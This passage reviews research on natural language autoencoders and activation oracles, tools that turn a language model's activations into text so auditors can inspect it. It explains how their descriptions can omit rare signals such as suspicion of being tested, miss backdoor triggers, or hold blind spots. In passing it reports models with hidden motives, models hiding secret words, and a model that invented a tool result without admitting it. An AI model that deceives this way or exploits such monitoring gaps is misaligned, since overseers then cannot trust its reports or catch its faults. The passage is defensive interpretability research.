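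Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, a round of supervised training on text written by another model. They cut off passages at random points and save the target model's activation at the last token of each. Claude Opus 4.5 then writes a short analysis of each shortened passage. The verbalizer learns to produce the analysis from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the analysis. One passage, about a purge at the Korean court in 1519, breaks off in the middle of "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude's analysis covers the formal historical style, the sequence of dated events, and the need to complete the name.

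The warm start alone usually brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. But supervised training normally requires correct answers, and the analyses are guesses about what a model might represent at that point, because Claude is given only the passage and never the activation. An analysis could well mention a detail that the target model had already dropped, and the verbalizer would then learn to state something the activation doesn't support.

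The prompt for these analyses also shapes the descriptions. It specifies four or five features that would be most useful to a language model for predicting the next tokens, with genre, tone, grammar and unfinished lists as examples. The last feature must concern the end of the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and inevitably introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these by using mainly web-style text, where Claude has no assistant's personality to speculate about, but they did not study the question carefully. The descriptions keep the format of the analyses, short paragraphs with a topic heading, through all the later training. A plan that won't affect the next few words has no obvious place in this format, though reinforcement learning can add it to the description if it helps the reconstructor.

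Chalnev gives a reason to think that the verbalizer's starting point affects the content of its output as well as the style. If the verbalizer starts out writing descriptions, the reconstructor learns to work from descriptions, which in turn rewards the verbalizer for writing them. The same loop reinforces guessing when the verbalizer starts out by guessing the original text.

A second safeguard operates during reinforcement learning. The software subtracts a penalty from the reward when the verbalizer drifts away from the version that came out of the warm start. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

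$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P_{\text{now}}(z \mid h)}{P_{\text{start}}(z \mid h)}\right]$$

The fraction compares the probability that the current verbalizer would write $z$ with the probability that the starting version would have. The starting version would almost never have written a garbled string, so a verbalizer that favours one incurs a large penalty. The penalty protects fluency by holding the verbalizer close to Claude's guesses, including any biases in them. Even with the penalty, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the writing got steadily worse over training.

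Another shortcut is for the verbalizer to copy the text that the target model has just read. This could give a good reconstruction, but an overseer would learn nothing new from it. The Claude NLAs' descriptions sometimes quote the text, but they are under 500 tokens long, so they can't fully reproduce the many training passages that are longer.

Even a short quotation can allow a fairly accurate reconstruction, though. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, without a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. The researchers ran this check because one of their variants, which read 12 neighbouring activations at once, repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text in its descriptions, compared with 2.8 for the standard design. The variant reached an FVE of about 0.8, so a dozen quoted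 tokens could account for most of that score. It did no worse than the standard NLA on most of the tests of useful content, so the researchers don't currently consider the quoting a serious problem. But a good reconstruction doesn't establish that a description is informative or true.

### What the training achieves and what it costs

The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of reinforcement learning. The score rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount. Smaller models can also score well. *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, kitft's page for a publicly downloadable verbalizer, reports an FVE of 0.752 for Qwen2.5-7B on its training data.

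FVE is an unreliable way to rank NLAs. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, yet its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they contained information known to be in the context. The target models differ in too many ways to say why.

For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. It took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 processors each, or 576 processor-hours, not counting the warm start. Training the activation oracle for Llama 3.3 70B, a model more than twice the size, took 90 processor-hours on slightly newer hardware. The NLA takes more compute because researchers must train two language models together, and because the verbalizer must write whole descriptions before they can be scored. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the method may need too much compute to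 be practical for the largest models.

It therefore matters whether one NLA can work on several versions of a model. An auditor will often receive a fine-tuned copy, and *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) estimates that training a new verbalizer for each copy would cost more than the audit. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that an NLA can work on lightly fine-tuned versions of its target model without retraining. Reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest model they tested, which is somewhat discouraging because retraining costs most for the largest models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw good transfer, but did not examine it closely.

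More training doesn't always produce better descriptions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* used tasks that resemble auditing to score NLAs repeatedly during training. All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, some continued to rise, but others levelled off or fell, even though reconstruction was still improving. For example, descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method behind the target model's answer to a maths problem, or to reveal when the author of a passage had lived. The researchers suggest that such information helps reconstruction too little, so the verbalizer gradually replaces it with details that help more. If they are right, the problem is the training objective, and more computing power won't fix it.

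One partial remedy is to bring back supervision where the right answer is available. After the standard 500 rounds, the same researchers trained for another 50 with an additional reward for accuracy. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, received the text before the activation and four possible continuations, and scored each description from 1 to 9. This substantially raised the share of checkable claims that were correct. When the researchers applied the reward throughout training, however, the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by being vague. For a passage about a university's Korean programme, the baseline description named the wrong institutions, while the supervised version mentioned only an "academic event" at a "likely university setting".

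The judge is also instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, since nobody can check them. The extra reward therefore depends only on the accuracy of claims about the text, which an overseer could check against the transcript anyway. It is unknown whether accuracy about the text carries over to claims about what the model intends.

### Other versions of the idea

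Fraser-Taliente devised the NLA during a research fellowship at Anthropic. The acknowledgements in his team's paper credit Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt with proposing a similar architecture in 2023, which they called a Consistency Lens.

Chalnev's version is smaller, and the claims made for it are more modest. It reads activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, and its verbalizer and reconstructor are both LoRA fine-tunes of that model. For the warm start, the verbalizer trains on about 50,000 examples of the kind used for activation oracles, rather than on summaries. It then trains for 4,000 steps of GRPO with four descriptions per activation and a KL penalty.

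Chalnev scores reconstructions by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. This is closer to the NLA's objective than it looks. For two vectors of length 1 separated by an angle $\theta$,

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

so minimizing the squared distance and maximizing the cosine come to the same thing. Both methods discard whatever information an activation's original length carried.

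The reconstructions reached a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The descriptions tended to get the structure of a situation right and the details wrong. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, the verbalizer described Sarah giving away marbles. A description led back to the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. Chalnev takes this mainly as confirmation that the round trip works, while Denamganaï cites it as the earliest evidence that the objective can identify an activation without describing it. Chalnev describes the outputs as usually being guesses about the surrounding text.

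He attributes this partly to the reconstructor being a fine-tune of the target model, as it is in the standard NLA. Text that resembles the original passage will put the reconstructor into nearly the same internal state, so guessing the passage is very effective. He proposes trying a different kind of reconstructor, though he isn't sure it would help.

### Open descriptions and answers to questions

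Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the output of an NLA's verbalizer is better evidence than an activation oracle's answer because the verbalizer isn't responding to a question. For the English prompt that Claude answered in Russian, the verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian although nobody had asked about it. An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" could have said yes just because that answer was plausible.

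Evidence is stronger when it would be unlikely to appear if the activation contained nothing relevant. In that case, a verbalizer would still be quite likely to answer yes to a yes/no question, but much less likely to mention one particular language unprompted. This is especially so because references to non-target foreign languages stayed near zero across five transcripts, each with a different target language. Unprompted mentions are weaker evidence for topics that a verbalizer brings up habitually, because they could easily be noise.

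Open descriptions also help when researchers don't know what to ask. At the start of an audit, they may have only a strange transcript and a few hunches, so they probably wouldn't think to ask an oracle about the user's native language.

Question answering also has practical problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles for Opus 4.6 and found that slightly rewording a question changed scores by up to 10% in either direction. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently answered that a certain name was meant to be memorable, which was irrelevant. The team finds such errors harder to spot than an NLA's because the oracle's made-up answers fit the question. They acknowledge that their training recipe was minimal, but *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports similar trouble with the published oracles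 for Qwen3, where many apparent successes came from text inversion.

The main weakness of an open description is that it may omit what the overseer wants to know, whereas an oracle's answer has to address the overseer's question. The description's length is limited, and training favors whatever content helps the reconstructor. If a description doesn't mention deception, the activation may contain nothing about deception, or a few words about the text's genre may have improved the score more.

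Chalnev measured how much information the descriptions leave out. A judge model read each description and answered a yes/no question about the text. He compared its answers with those of linear probes trained to read the same property directly from the activation.

| Property | Linear probe | Judge reading the description |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
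| Whether a news story is about sport | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The descriptions are nearly as accurate as the probes at identifying the topic of a news story, which almost any description would mention. They do no better than chance at identifying the language of the text. Chalnev suspected this was because he had trained the verbalizer only on English, and a version trained on multilingual data reached 78.5%.

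Researchers can combine the two approaches by training an NLA first and then teaching its verbalizer to answer questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with verbalizers from four stages of NLA training for Opus 4.6, and all of the resulting oracles beat one trained directly on question answering. However, the oracle whose verbalizer had been through only the warm start sometimes beat those whose verbalizers had also had reinforcement learning. Preparing the oracle with context prediction, which takes much less compute, often worked about as well, though with two or three million such examples the oracle sometimes ignored the question and recited the preceding text. For now, the team doesn't consider an NLA the most practical starting point for an oracle.

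## What is lost between the signal and the text?

A verbalizer can't put more information about the target model into a description than it receives. Let $Y$ be a hidden property, such as whether the model takes a scene for a test, let $h$ be the activation, and let $z$ be the description. The mutual information $I(Y;h)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing $h$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. If the verbalizer has no other source of information about $Y$, a theorem called the data-processing inequality applies:

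$$I(Y;z) \le I(Y;h)$$

Suppose the best possible reader of the activation could tell 90% of the time whether the model suspects a test. Nobody who has only the description can do better than that, however good the verbalizer is. A more capable model has the same limit if it sees only the description, without the transcript or the activation.

The condition about other sources can fail in practice. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited the model with the hidden motive, they started the verbalizer as a copy of that model. They point out that its weights therefore held implicit knowledge of the documents that had taught the motive. Its descriptions could reveal things about the model that the activation didn't contain. This helps an auditor who wants to know whether the model has the motive, but it is weaker evidence that the motive was active at that moment.

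### Why text can still help

The inequality applies to what an ideal reader could extract, but people are very poor at reading vectors. An image file contains the whole picture, but nobody can recognize a face from its bytes. Displaying the picture makes that information usable without adding any.

The same effect explains the native-language test in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, where Qwen3-8B did better with descriptions than with the essays, although the descriptions derive from the essays and can't contain more information about the writer. Qwen also did better with descriptions at identifying a blogger's age group or the period in which a book was written. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better than Qwen from the original texts alone, so the texts already contained the clues, but Qwen needed them in a different form. How much a description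 helps therefore depends on the reader, and it can help a person a lot when the alternative is reading 4,096 raw numbers.

### How a high score can hide an omission

Because FVE measures geometric variation, leaving out something that matters a great deal to an overseer can cost almost nothing.

Suppose that the activations have a total variance of 1, and that one direction, the unit vector $u$, encodes whether the model suspects a test. The component along $u$ is about +0.032 when the model suspects one and −0.032 when it doesn't, and each happens half the time. The variance along $u$ is then 0.032², or about 0.001, which is 0.1% of the total. Now take a description that captures everything else perfectly and never mentions the suspicion. The reconstructor can still guess the average value along $u$, so the omission costs

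$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u \cdot h)}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2\right]} = 0.001$$

and the FVE is 0.999. The cost is smaller still if other parts of the text give the reconstructor a hint about the suspicion. A linear probe that computes $u \cdot h$ would only have to check whether the result is positive, and if nothing else varies along $u$, it would be right every time. Actual NLAs leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, which is enough room for hundreds of omissions of this size.

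It gets worse if the property is rare. If a fraction $p$ of activations have the property, and having it shifts the activation by a distance $\Delta$ along $u$, the variance it contributes is

$$p(1-p)\Delta^2$$

In the example, $\Delta$ is about 0.063. If the model suspects a test in only 1% of activations, the variance falls from 0.001 to about 0.00004. Such suspicion is probably rare in NLA training data, since about 95% of the text used to train the Claude NLAs resembled ordinary pretraining text. The expression also falls to zero when $p$ is 1. A motive that left the same trace in every activation would be part of the average, so the reconstructor could learn it as a constant, and mentioning it in the verbalizer's description would not improve the reconstruction.

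Omissions like these help explain how a description can identify an activation without describing it, as Denamganaï concludes from Chalnev's results. A few distinctive details are enough to tell one activation from the others, but an overseer may be looking for different details.

Omissions may also have causes other than low reward. In one test in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Qwen3-8B reads 30 multiple-choice questions with a symbol next to each correct answer, then a final question with the symbol next to a wrong one. A judge has to tell from a description whether the misleading symbol caused a wrong answer. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and no change to the training recipe helped. The researchers suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the symbol, in which case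 no verbalizer could supply it. By contrast, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words for most of the training run, so some omissions may occur because the verbalizer hasn't finished learning.

### Length and layer

A description of about 500 tokens can't contain everything in an activation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 16.6 bits, so the whole description can carry at most about 8,300. Readable English carries far less than that because so much of it is predictable. An activation of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 65,500 bits. Much of that precision is probably noise, so this calculation shows only that the verbalizer has to choose what to include.

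Shortening a description loses more information. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compressed descriptions to two or three sentences, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell substantially, whereas shuffling the points or translating them into French made little difference. An overseer with thousands of descriptions will probably read summaries, and so miss more detail.

Information can be lost before the verbalizer starts, depending on which layer it reads. The model whose hidden motive showed up only in the earlier of two layers had learned to do whatever it believed would please reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Descriptions of the later layer often mentioned the model's individual biases, so an overseer who read only those descriptions would have learned about its odd habits but not the reason for them. The verbalizer was probably not at fault,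 because earlier research with SAEs had also failed to find features for reward-model bias in the later layers.

Each publicly released NLA reads a single layer, such as layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B or layer 53 of Llama 3.3 70B. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* suggests that this is a limitation. Its standard NLA was trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, but for six Taboo models it revealed the secret word more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer. When the researchers inserted a concept at layer 12, descriptions of layers 12 and 18 mentioned it more reliably than descriptions of layer 24.

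The researchers then trained a verbalizer that reads 28 layers at once. It was more sensitive than the standard version to information in the early layers, and did about as well or better on the other tests. But they still trained the reconstructor to rebuild only layer 24, because rebuilding more layers brought no clear benefit. Training therefore does little to encourage the verbalizer to describe information in layer 12 unless that information also helps to reconstruct layer 24.

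### Which tokens get read

An NLA's description can be clear when the activation comes from one token and uninformative when it comes from a few tokens later. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested four NLAs on word analogies. They added and subtracted the activations of three words to represent a fourth. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should give "queen". The descriptions named the fourth word 80% to 87% of the time when the activations came from the words themselves. They named none of the four words for any model when the activations came from the template token shortly afterwards that gives the speaker's role. When the activations came from the newline after that token, the descriptions named the fourth word again for Llama 3.3 70B but not for the three smaller models.

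Random sampling works well for information that appears throughout a transcript. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* found the secret word in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions across twelve Taboo models. A single description will usually omit the word, but 50 descriptions would almost certainly include it at least once if the positions were independent.

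A brief signal is much easier to miss. If a model's remark about being tested takes up 1% of a long response, 50 randomly chosen tokens have about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of all falling outside it. This partly explains why the descriptions in Anthropic's blackmail test showed less awareness of being tested than Claude's own writing did. A larger sample might not have helped there, since even descriptions taken right next to such a remark didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

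### The cost of reading everything

Describing every token would avoid the sampling problem, but each description is about 500 tokens long, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens, roughly the practical limit, would produce about 5 million tokens of text. Someone, or more likely another model, would then have to read it. Transcripts in production audits are often longer than 10,000 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rule out describing every token when monitoring a model throughout reinforcement learning. SAEs and linear probes might need little enough compute for that, since a probe computes only one weighted sum per token, while a verbalizer has to run a whole language model hundreds of times to describe one token.

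An overseer could run a probe on every token and generate descriptions only where the probe responds. But a probe detects only a property chosen in advance, so this approach loses some of the main advantage of open descriptions.

Another way to reduce computation is to average the activations in a stretch of text and describe the average. With a window of 64 tokens, the verbalizer writes one description instead of 64. Averaging shrinks a signal that occurs at only one of those tokens to 1/64 of its strength. Unrelated content that varies independently from token to token shrinks only to about 1/8, the square root of 1/64, so the signal becomes eight times weaker relative to the background. A signal present at all 64 tokens keeps its full strength and becomes eight times stronger relative to the background.

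*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* found that widening the window can make descriptions either less or more informative. In the Taboo models, the secret word appears in descriptions mainly at the start of the assistant's turn, and wider windows revealed it less often. The other test used cases in which Qwen3-8B couldn't complete a clerical task because a tool was broken, invented a result and didn't admit it. Descriptions anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to indicate that it was made up, with phrases such as "mock license records". Wider windows helped here until they extended beyond the passage, though results on this test varied a lot between training runs.

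An NLA trained on activations averaged over windows of up to 256 tokens recovered secret words and inserted concepts from wide windows better than an NLA without that training. No single width is best for everything, though, and an overseer usually won't know in advance whether the signal is brief or persistent.

### Strength, uncertainty and geometry

A linear probe returns a number, and its developers can test what a score of 0.8 means in practice. In a description, the text might "suggest" a test or the model might be "likely" to refuse, but nobody has established what probabilities these words correspond to. Some of them may be a habit of style. When Claude wrote the warm-start analyses for the Claude NLAs, it was prompted to use words like "often" and "typically" where the model would be uncertain. A verbalizer trained on those analyses could have learned when Claude tends to hedge rather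 than when the target model is unsure.

The strength of a signal is also hard to recover from the text, partly because rescaling removes the activation's overall length. Rescaling preserves the relative strength of two concepts, which affects the vector's direction, but prose is an imprecise way to convey that one component is 1.4 times as large as another.

Sampling several descriptions of one activation gives a rough measure of how strongly the activation supports a claim. The verbalizer's wording is partly random, so a faint signal may appear in one description and not in the next. Blasi Núñez and colleagues sampled four descriptions per vector and recorded both how often a single description contained the target word and how often at least one of the four did. A claim that appears in 40 of 50 descriptions presumably has more support in the activation than one that appears in two. But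 this frequency doesn't measure the target model's confidence, and each additional sample takes as much compute as the first.

In some cases the uncertainty disappears inside the target model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 ambiguous inputs by blending the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. They put the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation's position between the two countries roughly followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it was close to one country or the other. An accurate description of a later layer would therefore name one country, and an overseer reading it would not learn that the input had been ambiguous.

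Some of the vector arithmetic carries over into text. In the word analogies, the descriptions often mentioned the words that researchers had added and almost never mentioned the word they had subtracted. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs read out what an activation encodes at one point and provide no insight into the geometry of the model's representations, how they combine across layers, or the algorithm the model is carrying out. Researchers who want to know whether a model represents two concepts in similar ways still need to measure the vectors.

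### Information that doesn't reach words

So far, the losses have come from reading too little, or from text that is too short or imprecise. A model may also use some information that neither it nor a verbalizer built from it can express, such as a backdoor trigger that the model can't name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this concern speculative and say it doesn't appear to have been a barrier in their audits so far. That is only mildly reassuring, because auditors who miss a trigger usually can't tell that they missed it.

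Gurnee and colleagues' study, which Anthropic published in July 2026, gives the most detailed evidence on which information a model can put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the activations for each token in the vocabulary. The direction is the one that makes the model more likely to output that token, now or later, on average over 1,000 prompts. To find it, the researchers calculate how a small change to an activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ affects the final layer at that token and every later one:

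$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

They then combine this matrix with the model's last step, which turns the final layer's output into token scores. Averaging over many prompts identifies what the model could report in general, rather than what it is about to write.

Only about 25 of these word directions are typically active at once, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but they have a disproportionate effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split the model's representation of each item into the part that lies along word directions, typically 6% to 7% of its variance, and the remainder. Then they swapped one item for another in only one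 part at a time, with both parts scaled to the same size. Swapping the part along word directions put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

The model can still use information that doesn't appear in these directions. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it breaks its own lines at about the right place, so it must be keeping track of their length. Yet no numbers appear in the lens readout, and altering the word directions for numbers doesn't move the line breaks. When asked for the length of a line in the same passage, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the readout at twenty positions. Altering those numbers changed the answer to "65". The model used the line length in both cases, but the length was available for report only when the task called for it.

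An overseer can't tell from an accurate readout whether the representation it describes affects what the model does next. For example, while a model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout both when the task was to continue the text and when it was to name a famous author in that language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the activations changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

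Much of the model's routine processing doesn't depend on the active word directions. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed them, the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before, but its accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero under the heaviest suppression. If this holds more widely, an overseer would have a better chance of seeing a plan the model has to work out than a harmful habit it can carry out without reasoning, and a backdoor could well be more like a habit.

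These results are about what the target model can report, and a trained verbalizer may be able to read more. NLAs explain 60% to 80% of the variance, far more than the word directions account for, although the figures come from different models and methods. The descriptions may not put all of this into words, because a reconstructor given "formal historical prose" can probably fill in a lot of routine grammar on its own. The Jacobian lens may also miss some of what the model can express, because it handles only single-token concepts and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model.

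### Blind spots in the verbalizer

Sometimes the information reaches the verbalizer and still doesn't appear in its answer. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, studied copies of Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five secret words. When an oracle was trained on the activations of a particular copy, it became worse at naming that copy's secret word. This result is for the copies that gave hints about their word but avoided saying it.

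| The oracle learned from activations of | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The blind spot depends on the word rather than on the model being examined. When a single model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on a "moon" model did the opposite.

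The word was apparently still present inside the oracle. On prompts that asked for a hint, linear probes on the oracle's own late layers identified the secret word about 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The probes did about equally well on oracles with and without the blind spot. Bersia and Gaintseva also switched off the oracle's extra training in one group of layers at a time. Switching it off in layers 18 to 23 restored the probability of the right word the most and most consistently, which suggests that the training had changed how the oracle turns its internal state into an answer. The oracle was often confident in a wrong word, so it gave no useful warning of its errors.

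Bersia and Gaintseva note that a probe on the target models' activations may detect the individual fine-tuned copy instead of the concept, and the probes inside the oracle may have the same problem. The experiments on switching off layers don't depend on probes, so they are stronger evidence than the probe results. The study covers five words and one model with 8 billion parameters, and the differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse outright.

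The cause isn't known. An oracle may learn to ignore a concept that is present in all its training activations, because the concept never helps it tell one answer from another. Similarly, an NLA can omit a constant motive without penalty. However, the NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues initialized from their model with a hidden motive later mentioned that motive, so training on a suspect model doesn't always produce a blind spot. Before relying on a verbalizer trained this way, an auditor could compare its answers with those of one trained on the original model.

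### What a linear probe could miss

Verbalizers may also be able to read information that simpler tools can't. Linear probes and SAEs take weighted sums, and some properties can't be read from a weighted sum. For example, suppose $x$ is +1 if the model takes a statement to be true and −1 if it takes it to be false, and $y$ is +1 if the model is about to assert the statement and −1 if it is about to deny it. The model is about to lie when $x$ and $y$ differ.

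Let $x$ be 1 if the model takes a claim to be true and $-1$ if it takes it to be false, and let $y$ be 1 if the model is about to affirm the claim and $-1$ if it is about to deny it. A linear probe computes $ax + by$ for some weights $a$ and $b$. The two lying cases score $a - b$ and $b - a$, and the two honest cases score $a + b$ and $-a - b$, so both pairs average to zero. No threshold can separate the lying cases from the honest ones, because the two averages would then have to differ. A verbalizer has many layers that can combine the two facts, so it could in principle write that the model is about to contradict what it takes to be true.

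Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that access to nonlinear information is possible. Bauer and colleagues' comparison of oracles with linear probes showed little sign of it, as did Chalnev's comparison of descriptions with linear probes. But those comparisons mostly involved properties that a linear probe reads well, so they aren't a good test of the idea. A small nonlinear probe could also detect the lie in this example, if researchers had labelled cases to train it on.

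The same ability to combine facts makes the verbalizer's answer harder to interpret. The target model might represent both $x$ and $y$ without representing that they conflict. If the verbalizer then reports a lie, it could be right that the two facts conflict and still attribute to the target model a conclusion that model never reached.

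## Do the descriptions reveal anything the transcript does not?

Even an accurate description adds little if the overseer could have learned the same thing from the transcript, which takes far less computing power to read. The sets of settled claims that Denamganaï defines show where a description could add something. Let $X$ be everything the overseer reads, transcript included, let $A_X$ be the claims that this settles, and let $A_{\text{input}}$ be the claims that the conversation settles by itself. Any advantage over reading the transcript then lies in

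$$A_X \setminus A_{\text{input}}$$

which contains the claims in the first set that are not in the second. In the Kyle case, this leaves out the affair, which is in the emails, but could include Claude's suspicion of a test. An overseer who reads only descriptions could even do worse than one who reads only the transcript, because an activation need not keep every detail of the input.

This argument is about what a reader could work out in principle. A description might still help a busy overseer notice an easily missed clue in the transcript. But a capable model reading the transcript might find the same clue, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the native-language test. Descriptions are worth producing only if they contain something a good reader of the transcript wouldn't find.

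### Tests that a text reader can pass

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* defines information as privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internals but not through ordinary access such as prompting. The researchers first checked whether the usual tests of verbalizers measure this. In those tests, the target model reads a short text that mentions, for example, a country, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the target model's activations. As a control, the researchers gave the text and the question to the same language model without any activations.

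The table shows the proportion of correct answers, averaged over six categories of fact.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Results varied by task. For Llama, the LatentQA verbalizer was significantly better than the text-only model at naming an athlete's sport (84% against 76%) and position (66% against 59%), but worse at naming the country a food comes from (45% against 58%). Some of its advantage may come from the scoring, which counted only the first 20 tokens of each answer. A verbalizer trained on short answers usually gives its answer within that limit, but an ordinary chat model may not. The Patchscopes figures are also unstable. Running the same tests one after another instead of in parallel raised Llama's average from 0.38 to 0.49, which is still well below the text-only score.

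These results don't show that verbalizers make no use of activations, since a high score does show that the activations still identify the country, though it shows only that. The verbalizer and the target model started as copies of the same model, so both contain the fact that Japan uses the yen, and a correct answer doesn't show which of them supplied it.

The researchers then tested whether text inversion could produce similar scores. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from layer 15 activations. Given the activations of every token, this model reproduced the text almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording. When an ordinary Llama answered the questions from this rebuilt text, it averaged about 64%, the same as the LatentQA verbalizer.

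A single activation preserved much less. The reconstruction of "released in the United States on May 2, 2003" kept the country but changed the date to September 23, 2003. In another case, Pizza Hut Park became the Emirates Stadium. Even so, answers based on these reconstructions averaged about 30% with the better of two inversion models. Patchscopes averaged 38% when an answer from any insertion layer counted. With one fixed pair of layers, it averaged under 10%, and the reconstructions did better in five of the six categories.

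Verbalizers could be getting their scores by reconstructing the text, though none of this proves it. If they are, the overseer is getting an imperfect copy of something already in the transcript.

### Facts about invented people

To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's, the researchers built PersonaQA, a dataset about 72 invented people. Each has a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. The researchers fine-tuned the target model on 500 biographies and interviews per person, then saved its activations on the sentence "My name is" followed by a name. The verbalizer had not been trained on any of these texts. There are three versions:

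| Version | Example | What would help someone guess |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaQA | Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan and likes cricket | Associations with the name |
| PersonaQA-Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz is from France and likes skiing | How common each answer is |
| PersonaQA-Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria and likes zephyrball | Nothing |

The LatentQA verbalizer for Llama named the right country 72% of the time in the first version, twice as often as the text-only model, but only 3% of the time in the shuffled version. Its higher accuracy in the first version is therefore not good evidence of privileged information. When the researchers kept the activations of the target model that had learned the shuffled facts but scored the verbalizer's answers against the original facts, 94% of the countries were correct. For example, after the target model had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French,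 the verbalizer would typically still have answered Pakistan.

Patchscopes scored higher on the shuffled facts, finding 24% of the favourite sports and 27% of the favourite board games. Some of these could be lucky guesses, because Patchscopes gets one attempt per insertion layer and the number of well-known sports and board games is limited. A text-only model given the same number of attempts found 19% of each.

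On PersonaQA-Fantasy, both verbalizers scored zero for all six attributes, although the target model had learned many of the facts. When prompted directly, it gave the right country 86% of the time and the right board game 50% of the time.

The zero comes from a very demanding test. The verbalizer would have to produce "zephyrball", a word it had never encountered, from activations alone. The target model may well not represent the person's favourite board game while reading "My name is Gravos Brixuna", so the failure could come from the activations as much as from the verbalizer. Linear probes give some idea of what the activations contained. The researchers trained them on a larger version of the dataset, with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. The probes averaged about 25% accuracy on people held out of training, compared with 10% for guessing among ten equally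 common answers. So the activations did contain some of the information, though apparently not in a form that was easy to read.

The researchers next taught a verbalizer about the fantasy world, leaving out the people they would test it on. Its average accuracy on those people was 24% with LatentQA and 35% with Patchscopes. They attribute the improvement to the overlap in knowledge between the two models. Another possible explanation is that the verbalizer could already read something from the activations and lacked only the vocabulary to express it.

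Their last experiment counts against this more favourable interpretation. The same verbalizer read activations from an ordinary Llama that had not learned anything about the fantasy world. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, but this one averaged 27% with LatentQA and 37% with Patchscopes. Some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses, because there were few possible answers. The comparison with the previous experiment also isn't exact, because this time, as the researchers describe it, the verbalizer had information about the people involved. But the result still shows that a verbalizer can attribute facts to a target model that never learned them.

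The researchers still call verbalization potentially promising, provided future tests control for where an answer comes from. They tested two methods on models with about 8 billion parameters, mostly using questions with short answers.

### What activation oracles recovered

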